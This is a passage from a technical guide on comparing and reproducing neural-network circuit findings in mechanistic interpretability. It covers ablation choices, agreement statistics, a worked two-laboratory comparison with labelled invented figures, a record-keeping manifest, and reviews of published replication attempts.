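The test should ablate individual edges rather than whole components. Ablating whole components leaves all the outgoing edges of the selected components intact, which may restore most of the difference between the two circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all outgoing edges raised the accuracy obtained with the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

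An average score can also hide two circuits that succeed on different prompts. The team can check this by recording whether each circuit answers each prompt correctly, but the raw rate of agreement is misleading. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of prompts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

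$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the circuits failed on exactly the same prompts, kappa would be 1.

In the word-frequency experiment, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of prompts. With the average accuracies in the earlier table, unrelated mistakes would produce agreement of about 77–91%. Mahale's IOI circuits also agreed barely more often than chance. Circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band, so the near-chance agreement isn't evidence of a separate mechanism for each band. But the circuits may fail on different prompts, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable on any particular prompt.

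Kappa is unstable when both circuits are almost always right, because it then depends on a few mistakes. In that case, the team can compare the circuits' logit differences on each prompt instead.

A third test replaces activations in the full model, so it doesn't depend on a discovered circuit. In the word-frequency experiment, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value from a prompt in another band. Each of the four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked equally well. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the model. The stream may already contain the answer by then, so although the result shows that the answer has the same format in every band, it is weaker evidence about how the model computed it.

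### Are structurally different circuits interchangeable?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when two circuits do the same task but share few edges. Chen and colleagues, who think a model has many circuits for the same task, found two subgraphs for IOI that were both 100% accurate but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges. A change in the task can't explain this difference.

A 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, separate from their resampling study, makes the same point in networks small enough to search completely. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained the networks on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size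 of the network. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that no amount of evidence can narrow the explanations to one.

Not all circuits for a task are equivalent. Two can both be accurate on the prompts a team tests but behave differently on others, as most of the IOI variants from Rai and colleagues did. Non-identifiability also depends on the criteria used to judge circuits. If several circuits pass one test, a stricter test, such as switching to a new template, may eliminate some of them.

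What each experiment changed helps explain the opposing results. When only the frequency of the words changed, circuits differed in structure but mostly performed the same function. When the syntax or the number of objects changed, many circuits failed on the new prompts. Not every rewording has a large effect, since paraphrases changed the circuits about as much as new datasets did in Méloux and colleagues' resampling study. A team can't know which outcome a new pair of templates will give without testing each template's circuit on the other's prompts.

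### Reporting results by template

Every prompt in a saved dataset should have a label that identifies its template, including details such as the order of the names. Without these labels, a second team can't tell whether its own prompts contain the same mix of templates. For example, Wu and colleagues use seven IOI sentence frames, each with the giver named first or second, which makes 14 templates.

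The team should then publish a score for each template as well as the average. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 on 14 templates and 0.10 on a fifteenth still averages 0.89 if each template has equal weight. Averaging edge scores can also hide differences between templates. An edge that scores 0.15 on one template and zero on the other 14 averages 0.01, which may be too low for it to enter the circuit.

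Reporting results for each template takes more prompts than reporting one overall result. If a team divides 1,000 prompts among 15 templates, each template gets about 67, and the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is almost four percentage points. The team should also report the full model's logit difference for each template, because Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme faithfulness scores usually came from prompts whose clean and corrupt versions produced nearly the same output.

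To test whether a circuit generalises, researchers can leave out one template, find the circuit on the others, and score it on the one they left out. Repeating this for every template shows which ones the circuit fails on. Until a circuit has passed such a test, "a circuit for these seven IOI templates in GPT-2 small" is a more accurate description than "the IOI circuit". If the circuit was found on a single template, the description should mention only that template.

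For datasets without templates, such as collections of exam questions, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before discovery. Their method lists the most important edges for each prompt, groups prompts with similar lists, and finds a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, it largely separated the two variants without using their labels, although the researchers set the number of groups. For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones. The groups can suggest where to look for a second mechanism, but confirming that there is one still requires swapping the circuits.

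## Comparing two circuits from different laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B each used EAP-IG to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Each circuit has 200 edges, and they share 120, which gives a Jaccard index of 120/280, or 0.43. All figures for these two laboratories are invented.

The disagreement could come from a numbering convention, the prompts, a setting or the model itself. It makes sense to start with the explanations that are quickest to check, because comparing two files takes seconds, while finding twenty new circuits can take days.

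### Five checks in order of cost

The compute figures below are for 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each backward pass counted as two forward passes. One EAP-IG run with five steps takes the equivalent of about 16,000 forward passes.

| Explanation | What to compute | What ends the search | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A hash of every weight matrix, and the logit difference on ten prompts | The weights differ, and a rerun on the same weights gives the same circuit | 20, plus 16,000 for the rerun |
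| Graph and identifiers | The number of edges, the translated edge lists, and the effect of patching five edges | The translated circuits match | 14 |
| Prompts and order | A hash of every pair, and the order of the IDs | The pairs match but their order differs, and restoring the order gives the same circuit | 0, plus 16,000 for the rerun |
| Settings | A list of the settings that differ, and a run with each one changed | Changing a setting turns one circuit into the other | 16,000 per run, or 0 if the setting affects only the selection of edges |
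| Sampling | Ten circuits per laboratory, each from new prompts | Circuits from different laboratories are as similar as circuits from the same one | 320,000 |

These costs depend heavily on the method. One ACDC run on 1,000 prompts, for example, takes about 32 million passes.

**Model weights.** Two revisions of a model can have identical weights, because a new revision may change only the description. Identical weights can also be saved in two file formats, and the files then have different hashes. The laboratories should therefore load the models and hash the weight matrices rather than the files. A and B get the same hashes.

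**Graph and identifiers.** Both graphs have 32,491 edges, but B numbers layers and heads from one. Before translation to a common numbering, the files share only nine edge names, for an index of 0.02. Translation raises the overlap to the 120 edges given above.

**Prompts and order.** The laboratories have no pairs in common, so A runs its own code on B's prompts. The new circuit shares 186 edges with B's published circuit, an index of 0.87. This single run shows that the prompts account for most of the disagreement. If the laboratories had used the same pairs in a different order, the next step would have been the reversal test.

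**Settings.** A used five EAP-IG steps and B used ten. When A repeated the run on B's prompts with ten steps, it got B's circuit exactly, so the number of steps explains the other 14 edges. If eight settings had differed, A could have changed four at once and then halved the remaining candidates with each run. This takes three runs instead of up to eight, but works only if a single setting is responsible.

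The laboratories know that their prompts caused nearly all of the disagreement. They don't yet know whether those prompts are two samples of the same kind of sentence or two different kinds. Before they run 320,000 passes on new circuits, a much smaller test can show whether the difference between the prompts affects the circuits' performance.

### Scoring both circuits on both sets of prompts

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks by running each circuit on the other tasks' prompts. Two laboratories can do the same with their evaluation subsets, which must not contain any prompts they used for discovery. With 1,000 pairs in each subset, this takes 8,000 passes, because each pair needs a clean run, a corrupt run and a run with each circuit. Scoring the shared edges on their own adds 2,000 passes.

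| Edges left intact | Faithfulness on A's prompts (invented) | Faithfulness on B's prompts (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A's circuit | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| B's circuit | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The 120 shared edges | 0.54 | 0.53 |

If A's circuit were simply better, it would score higher in both columns. If B's prompts were harder, both circuits would score lower on them. To remove both effects, write $f_{AB}$ for the faithfulness of A's circuit on B's prompts, and compute the average advantage of a circuit on its own laboratory's prompts:

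$$\frac{(f_{AA}-f_{BA})+(f_{BB}-f_{AB})}{2}$$

The advantage here is (0.01 + 0.01)/2, or 0.01. If the difference between the two circuits' scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, the standard error of the advantage is about 0.009, so the data are compatible with no advantage.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a table comparing circuits in Pythia-160m. The researchers found one circuit on their standard copying task and another on a version without the ten distracting words. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.54.

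| | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy on the standard task |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found on the standard task | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The paper summarises the table with a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, which matches the sum of the two cross-scores divided by the sum of the two own-task scores. The main pattern is that the standard circuit is better on both kinds of prompt, which the transfer efficiency doesn't show. By the formula above, the own-task advantage is only 2.9 percentage points. With 225 test prompts per task, its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated.

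Some researchers divide each cross-score by the score of the circuit found on the task being tested. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does this because even a task's own circuit need not match the full model. But the ratio can be high even when neither circuit explains much. If the task's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.10 and the other circuit has 0.08, the ratio is 80%. The laboratories should therefore publish the original scores as well.

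They also have to agree on the replacement values. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses mean ablation and keeps the means from a circuit's original task when it scores the circuit on another task. A low cross-score could come from unsuitable means rather than missing edges. Replacing activations with values from each prompt's corrupt partner avoids this, but if A and B corrupt their prompts differently, the two columns measure different things. In that case, both laboratories should score both circuits with each corruption.

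### Comparing the overlap with ordinary variation

Equal scores don't explain why the circuits share only 120 edges. An index of 0.43 is far above chance, since two random circuits of this size would share about one edge. Hanna and colleagues also tested overlaps against chance, but two circuits for the same task are almost certain to pass that test. It is more useful to compare 0.43 with the overlaps they measured. Circuits for different tasks usually had an edge index of 0.05 to 0.15, while circuits for variants of Greater-Than had about 0.4. The circuits from laboratories A and B, which perform the same task, therefore overlap about as much as those for closely related tasks did.

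The best way to judge the difference between the two circuits is to compare it with how much each laboratory's own circuit varies across samples. To measure that variation, laboratories A and B each generate ten new samples of 1,000 pairs and repeat their circuit discovery on each sample.

| Circuits compared | Number of comparisons | Average Jaccard index (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 45 | 0.46 |
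| Both from B | 45 | 0.48 |
| One from each | 100 | 0.46 |

Circuits from the same laboratory have an average index of 0.47, only 0.01 higher than circuits from different laboratories. The comparisons aren't independent, so an ordinary *t*-test would be misleading. Instead, a script can divide the twenty circuits into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in, say, 30% of cases, sampling is enough to explain the disagreement.

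*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar result. In three ACDC runs on Pythia-1.4b with new words from the same frequency band, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017.

The invented figures support three conclusions:

- The laboratories have no evidence that they found different mechanisms.
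- The 120 shared edges provide about 90% of either circuit's faithfulness, so they are the part most worth describing.
- Neither laboratory should present its other 80 edges as part of "the IOI circuit", because a new sample would probably replace many of them.

Both laboratories could still be wrong despite these figures. Each circuit leaves about 40% of the logit difference unexplained, and both come from EAP-IG, so they could share its errors. A circuit found with a different method would be a better check for shared errors than ten more samples.

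If circuits from different laboratories had been clearly less similar than circuits from the same laboratory, the next step would have been to compare the prompt templates, because the laboratories would probably have used different kinds of prompts.

Ten samples per laboratory may take too much compute with slower methods. The pipeline behind the 75 ACDC circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours. The researchers calculated that they needed two to five runs per condition to detect the small Jaccard index differences they found (0.013 to 0.032). Keeping only the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so A and B could also combine their twenty circuits this way.

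### Testing each circuit against random circuits

The comparison between A and B can't show whether a faithfulness of 0.6 is good for a circuit of 200 edges. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) introduced a test that compares a single circuit with random circuits of a chosen size. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it has enough edges. A circuit passes if they can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. With 1,000 prompts, this takes about 100,000 forward passes for each circuit tested.

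The random circuits can also be larger than the circuit being tested. The published IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The docstring circuit and a circuit for induction were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
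- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's scores should no longer depend on the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path added to the circuit.

Two of the six circuits they tested belong to small transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Both passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. (The caption of the results table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse some of these results, but the text makes clear that a tick means a pass.)

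Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence if the dataset is small, because a circuit passes when the test fails to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

Their minimality results suggest another reason two laboratories might disagree. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Suppose two laboratories each find a 200-edge circuit, with the same essential edges but different unnecessary ones. If 20% of each circuit is unnecessary, the circuits share 160 of 240 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.67. If 50% is unnecessary, they share 100 of 300, an index of 0.33.

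Another test compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random one. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with corrupt values changed the model's scores more than replacing the whole model's activations did. Zero ablation didn't produce this effect. Damage from removal is therefore a poor way to decide which laboratory has the better circuit.

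Later researchers have used the random comparison and pointed out what it leaves open. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits for the copying task beat 100 random sets of edges each. But the researchers drew edges uniformly instead of building paths, which would make the test too easy for a circuit as small as A's. If each edge of GPT-2 small has a probability $p$ of being in the random set, the expected number of complete paths from input to output is

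$$p\,(1+36p)^{12}(1+p)^{12}$$

because in each of the 12 layers a path can pass through one of 12 heads, by any of three inputs, and through the MLP. For 200 edges, $p$ is 0.006 and the result is 0.07. At least 92% of such random sets therefore have no complete path and a faithfulness of exactly zero. The problem is smaller for the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which contain a much larger share of their models' edges.

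Méloux and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues test only a fixed circuit. The circuits from laboratories A and B could both pass Shi and colleagues' tests and still share few edges, so comparing each circuit with random circuits can't replace resampling.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. A stronger version requires this of every component. Even then, the circuit may stay faithful when two components are removed together, if their effects cancel, so the strongest version requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

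### The manifest

A and B could trace their disagreement only because they had kept detailed records. A manifest puts those records in one file. A's might look like this, with invented values:

```yaml
model:
  id: openai-community/gpt2
  revision: 3f1c9e2          # use the full identifier
  weight_processing: none
  precision: float32
graph:
  identifiers: "a7.h3->a9.h6<q>"
  counts_from: 0
  embedding_sources: 1
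  edges: 32491
prompts:
  pairs: pairs.jsonl         # ID, template, clean and corrupt text
  pairs_sha256: 9b04c1e7     # use the full hash
  discovery_ids: discovery.txt     # 1,000 IDs in the order used
  evaluation_ids: evaluation.txt   # 1,000 other IDs, also in order
  pairing: by record
  batch_size: 50
discovery:
  method: EAP-IG (inputs), 5 steps
  corruption: replace second mention of repeated name
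  loss: minus logit difference
  cutoff: top 200 by absolute mean score, no pruning
evaluation:
  ablation: corrupt values, single edges, all positions
  metric: logit difference, ratio of averages
  faithfulness: 0.61
software:
  python: 3.11.9
  torch: 2.7.1
  transformer_lens: 2.18.0
  code_revision: 71ad0b4
  gpu: NVIDIA A100
results:
  edge_names: edges.txt
  edge_scores: scores.npy    # 32,491 edges x 1,000 pairs
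  resampling:
    samples: 10
    pairs_per_sample: 1000
    shared_prompts: none
    mean_jaccard: 0.46
    range: [0.39, 0.54]
```

The laboratory also has to publish the separate files that contain the prompts and scores. A hash can confirm that someone has the right prompts, but nobody can recover the prompts from it. The scores file needs its list of edge names.

The description of the `CircuitScores` record by Seth and colleagues doesn't mention a model revision, the exact prompts or their order, so a team that uses the record should save those separately.

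### Publishing every edge score

The manifest includes scores for all 32,491 edges, not just the 200 in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues encourage researchers to publish edge scores because a comparison could then give more weight to important edges. Readers can't tell from a list of selected edges whether an omitted edge narrowly missed the cutoff or had no effect.

Suppose each laboratory keeps its three highest-scoring edges:

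| Edge | A's score (invented) | B's score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A keeps edges 1, 2 and 3, and B keeps edges 1, 2 and 4, so their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. A weighted version uses the absolute scores $a_e$ and $b_e$:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(a_e,b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e,b_e)}$$

If the laboratories publish scores only for the edges they kept, the missing scores count as zero and the weighted index is 15/17, or 0.88. With all the scores, the index is 16.8/17, or 0.99. The laboratories' scores agree almost perfectly, and the index of 0.5 comes entirely from the cutoff. In a real model, thousands of tiny, noisy scores could dominate the sums, so it is better to include only edges that at least one laboratory selected. If the laboratories used different metrics, they have to rescale the scores first.

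Near misses of this kind occur in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used EAP-IG to rank the edges that ACDC had found in only one condition. Depending on the model, 59–84% of them fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, and their median rank was 1.1 to 3.3 times the cutoff rank, so many were borderline choices.

Complete scores also let a reader compare circuits at any size. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, plots the edge overlap between tasks in Gemma-3-12B over a range of circuit sizes. If A and B agreed on their top 50 edges but not their top 200, a reader could see this in such a plot without rerunning either model.

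With scores for each pair of prompts as well as the averages, a reader can do a version of the sampling check without running any forward passes. The reader can split each laboratory's 1,000 pairs into random halves, find a circuit from each half, and compare the overlap between circuits from the same laboratory with the overlap between circuits from different laboratories. Every comparison is between samples of 500 pairs with no prompts in common, and the reader can repeat the split hundreds of times. However, circuits from 500 pairs are less stable than the published ones.

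ACDC produces no comparable list of scores, but a team that uses it can save the change in KL divergence for each edge and the order in which the edges were tested. A second team can then see which edges were kept because their change exceeded the threshold by only a small margin.

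## What attempts to reproduce circuit findings have shown

Published disagreements have been harder to settle than the hypothetical one between laboratories A and B, and better records would have helped settle only some of them.

### Two algorithms for one small network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed papers that explain the same kind of small network differently. The network learns to combine two reorderings of five items. For example, given "swap the first two" and "reverse the order", it has to name the single reordering with the same effect as doing one after the other. Five items have 120 reorderings, which form the group $S_5$, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

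*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network uses representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix to every reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The paper confirmed this account with ablations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up for five and six items and concluded instead that neurons sort the reorderings into equal-sized classes called cosets, such as "all reorderings that put item 5 in first place".

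One of their example neurons receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first reordering, depending on its coset, and one of the same five values from the second. The sum is zero in 5 of the 25 combinations, exactly those where the combined reordering puts item 5 in first place. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so it outputs zero in 15 combinations. A second neuron with the signs reversed removes the ambiguity, because both neurons output zero only in the original five. With a pair like this for each item in each place, the network can identify any reordering.

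Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. (This is Wilson Wu's team, not the one that developed CEAP.) In their main example, the matrices act on a four-dimensional space in which the network has learned five evenly spaced vectors, and every matrix merely permutes those five. The input that a neuron gets from reordering $x$ is

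$$b^\top \rho(x)\, a$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix, $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed vector. Multiplying $b^\top$ by $\rho(x)$ gives one of the five vectors again, so the input can take at most five values. The 24 reorderings that lead to the same vector form a coset. The neurons therefore use the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described and also separate the cosets that Stander and colleagues described.

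Lan and colleagues call the first two papers partially correct but incomparable because of their methods. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the missing structure, and they tested all three explanations by turning them into proofs. Their program takes a trained network and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach even if the explanation is false, though a false explanation can lower that figure. It builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If that error is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right on that input.

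Checking all 14,400 inputs gives a network's exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation also has to save time. For $S_5$, the proof based on the newer explanation ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Proofs based on the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence for the newer explanation, but Wu and colleagues wrote all the proofs, and a supporter of either earlier explanation might have found a better one. The weaker guarantees for the other 55% of networks suggest that the newer explanation is still incomplete for some of them.

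Freezing the prompts couldn't have prevented this disagreement, since the full dataset contains every possible input. Scoring both explanations on the same trained weights with the same test would have helped. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that the precise circuits vary between networks, so a team that trains a new network can't be sure whether a different result comes from the network or the explanation. Stander and colleagues published their code and compared the two papers at length, but still found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident of their conclusions, even in such a simple setting.

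### Sparse-autoencoder circuits in GPT-2 small

A replication in GPT-2 small had a different kind of negative result. It tested a 2024 algorithm by Marks and colleagues that builds circuits from sparse-autoencoder features instead of attention heads. The algorithm multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss and keeps the features with the largest products at each stage of the model. It uses further gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes through later features. If feature A affects feature C partly through feature B, the algorithm has to subtract the effect of that route to avoid counting it twice.

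The replication asked whether the most important feature just before the output explained the model's prediction.

| Prompt | Model's first choice | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
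| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

Only the features for "Copyright" and "To be or not to be" seemed to match the model's first choice. Even so, the features that fed into these two either had no clear meaning or promoted casual exclamations. The replication concluded that approximations of single layers can't be chained together into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers would probably work better.

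Two matches out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. The count also depends on the judge, because "surnames of various Michaels" is a reasonable explanation of "Jordan". More prompts and a scoring rule fixed in advance would have made the result much easier to interpret.

The replication also found that ablating a feature with a clear meaning often had a sensible effect on the output. According to a later note, ablation results became clearer on a larger part of a dataset. The algorithm may therefore find features that matter without producing a graph that anyone can read as an explanation.

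### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, wanted circuits small enough to read in full. They point out that Marks and colleagues needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

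These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Besides measuring the circuits' size, Gao and colleagues deleted the circuits from the unpruned models, and performance on the tasks dropped sharply. They also noticed that the circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the preceding text, and predicted that a long list would dilute that signal. The unpruned model did make mistakes on long lists. This is strong evidence for that circuit, because the prediction was about the unpruned model on new inputs.

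Lan and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. This technique replaces activations with values from other prompts that are equivalent under the explanation being tested, and it can be a much stricter test. They cite an online comment by a researcher who applied it to the IOI circuit and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

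A later replication of the weight-sparse work trained new models on short stories and wrote its own pruning code. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, choosing a pronoun and a simplified form of IOI. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did. The main finding therefore held up fairly well, but several further tests suggested that the pruned circuits could differ from what the full model does:

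- The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which a male name should lead to "is" and a female name to "when". The real pronoun task needed about 10.
- In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words.
- Some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning. One that detected questions in the pruned model didn't do so in the full model.

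Another test used prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. These rules give different answers only on prompts with two men or two women. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name.

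The replication ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. If a manifest had listed a single seed, a second team could have reproduced one of these misleading circuits exactly. Repeating the runs revealed that the circuits varied, and testing them on a type of prompt left out of the search showed that many followed the wrong rule.

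The replication replaced pruned activations with zero, because that usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used means. Its write-up says that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The result shows that this kind of pruning can mislead, but not that the published Python circuits are wrong or that sparse training is a bad idea.

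Such failures can happen when a search leaves out two important nodes whose effects cancel. A better test ablates random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because it will sometimes remove one of the two without the other.

Layer normalisation gives pruning another shortcut, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then magnifies whatever is left. When the replication kept the full model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. On IOI, these circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this correction alone isn't enough.

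### Attribution graphs in open models

The broadest success so far has been with attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which transcoder features were active and how much each contributed to the others. Anthropic used them in ten studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model whose weights aren't public. Several groups then rebuilt the method for open models, as Lindsey and colleagues describe. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released the Circuit Tracer library, the research group EleutherAI wrote a separate library called Attribute, and the company Goodfire built its own internal version.

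The rebuilt tools found similar kinds of mechanism. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2 2B activates its Texas features first and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Hanna and Mueller studied how Llama-3.2 1B continues the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", which could be followed by "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence. Changing those features changed how the model continued, which is better evidence of their role than the graph alone.

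Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the original graphs, so these groups replicated the method and some types of finding, not particular circuits. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of the original findings recurred, but they don't say how many or list those that didn't. The separate implementations at EleutherAI and Goodfire are more independent evidence, because Lindsey also led the original study and Circuit Tracer came out of Anthropic's own programme.

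Goodfire's result on Greater-Than only partly matched earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who had described a more general mechanism. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", Goodfire's graph contained some features that respond only to years ending close to 11, and others that promote large numbers whatever the input. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The narrow features may come from the transcoder, because its training favours features that are rarely active. Goodfire's researchers suggest studying graphs for many different inputs, which could reveal a more general mechanism.

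Findings about addition also conflict. Some researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show lookup-table features, each of which responds to particular combinations of inputs. The transcoders used to build these graphs are trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so a graph can predict the right answers without showing the helix. Two laboratories using different tools could therefore describe different algorithms even if they study the same model with the same prompts.

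A second team also needs the details of how a transcoder was tested. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement score measures the share of influence in a graph that comes from the input rather than from the transcoder's errors. For GPT-2, they used 260 prompts and added a token to the start of each, because the model's first token has unusually large activations. Fine-tuning one set of transcoders to match the model's output more closely improved the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but worsened the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

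### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit stays the same as a model trains. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 saved checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

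In Pythia-160m, individual heads changed roles during training while the model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this role late in training, just as head 0 in layer 11 became a stronger successor head.

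The three steps of the IOI algorithm, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, also persisted. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step and found shares that were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. These shares did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

They designed these measures around the circuit they had found at the end of training. With a share of 60%, other routes may also contribute, and these could change without affecting the conclusion. Models that use "the same algorithm" can also differ in some ways. Pythia-160m doesn't use the heads that detect duplicate names directly, while larger models do. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared, help with IOI in Pythia but hurt performance in GPT-2's original circuit.

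For anyone comparing checkpoints, the main consequence is that a name such as `a4.h6` identifies a place in the model and not a role. Pythia trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, so step 10,000 falls at 21 billion tokens and step 20,000 at 42 billion. One team could report that `a4.h6` is a name mover at step 10,000, and another could report that it isn't at step 20,000. Both would be right. The file should therefore store the role separately, together with the checkpoint and the test that supports it (the score here is invented):

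```yaml
component: a4.h6
checkpoint: step 10000
role: name mover
role_test: copying of names on the saved IOI prompts
role_score: 0.82
```

Teams can then compare the heads' locations and roles separately. Suppose a circuit has ten heads, and three are replaced by heads from outside it that perform the same roles. The Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is 7/13, or 0.54, although every role is still filled.

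Tigges and colleagues also calculated a Jaccard index for the nodes and found that circuits in larger models were generally more stable. But they smoothed the values by averaging each with the one before, so a sudden drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would appear as 0.7. A team needs the unsmoothed values to find out when a head changes its role.

### How many failures fall under each heading

The three failures above and three from earlier sections make six cases. Assigning each a main cause takes some judgement, and two have a second cause.

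| Case | Main cause | Second cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two algorithms for $S_5$ | Interpretation | – |
| Sparse-autoencoder circuits in GPT-2 small | Interpretation | Statistics: only five prompts |
| Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models | Interpretation | Statistics: different runs gave different circuits |
| Miller and colleagues' new scores for published circuits | Interpretation | – |
| Autoencoder features that change with the training seed | Statistics | – |
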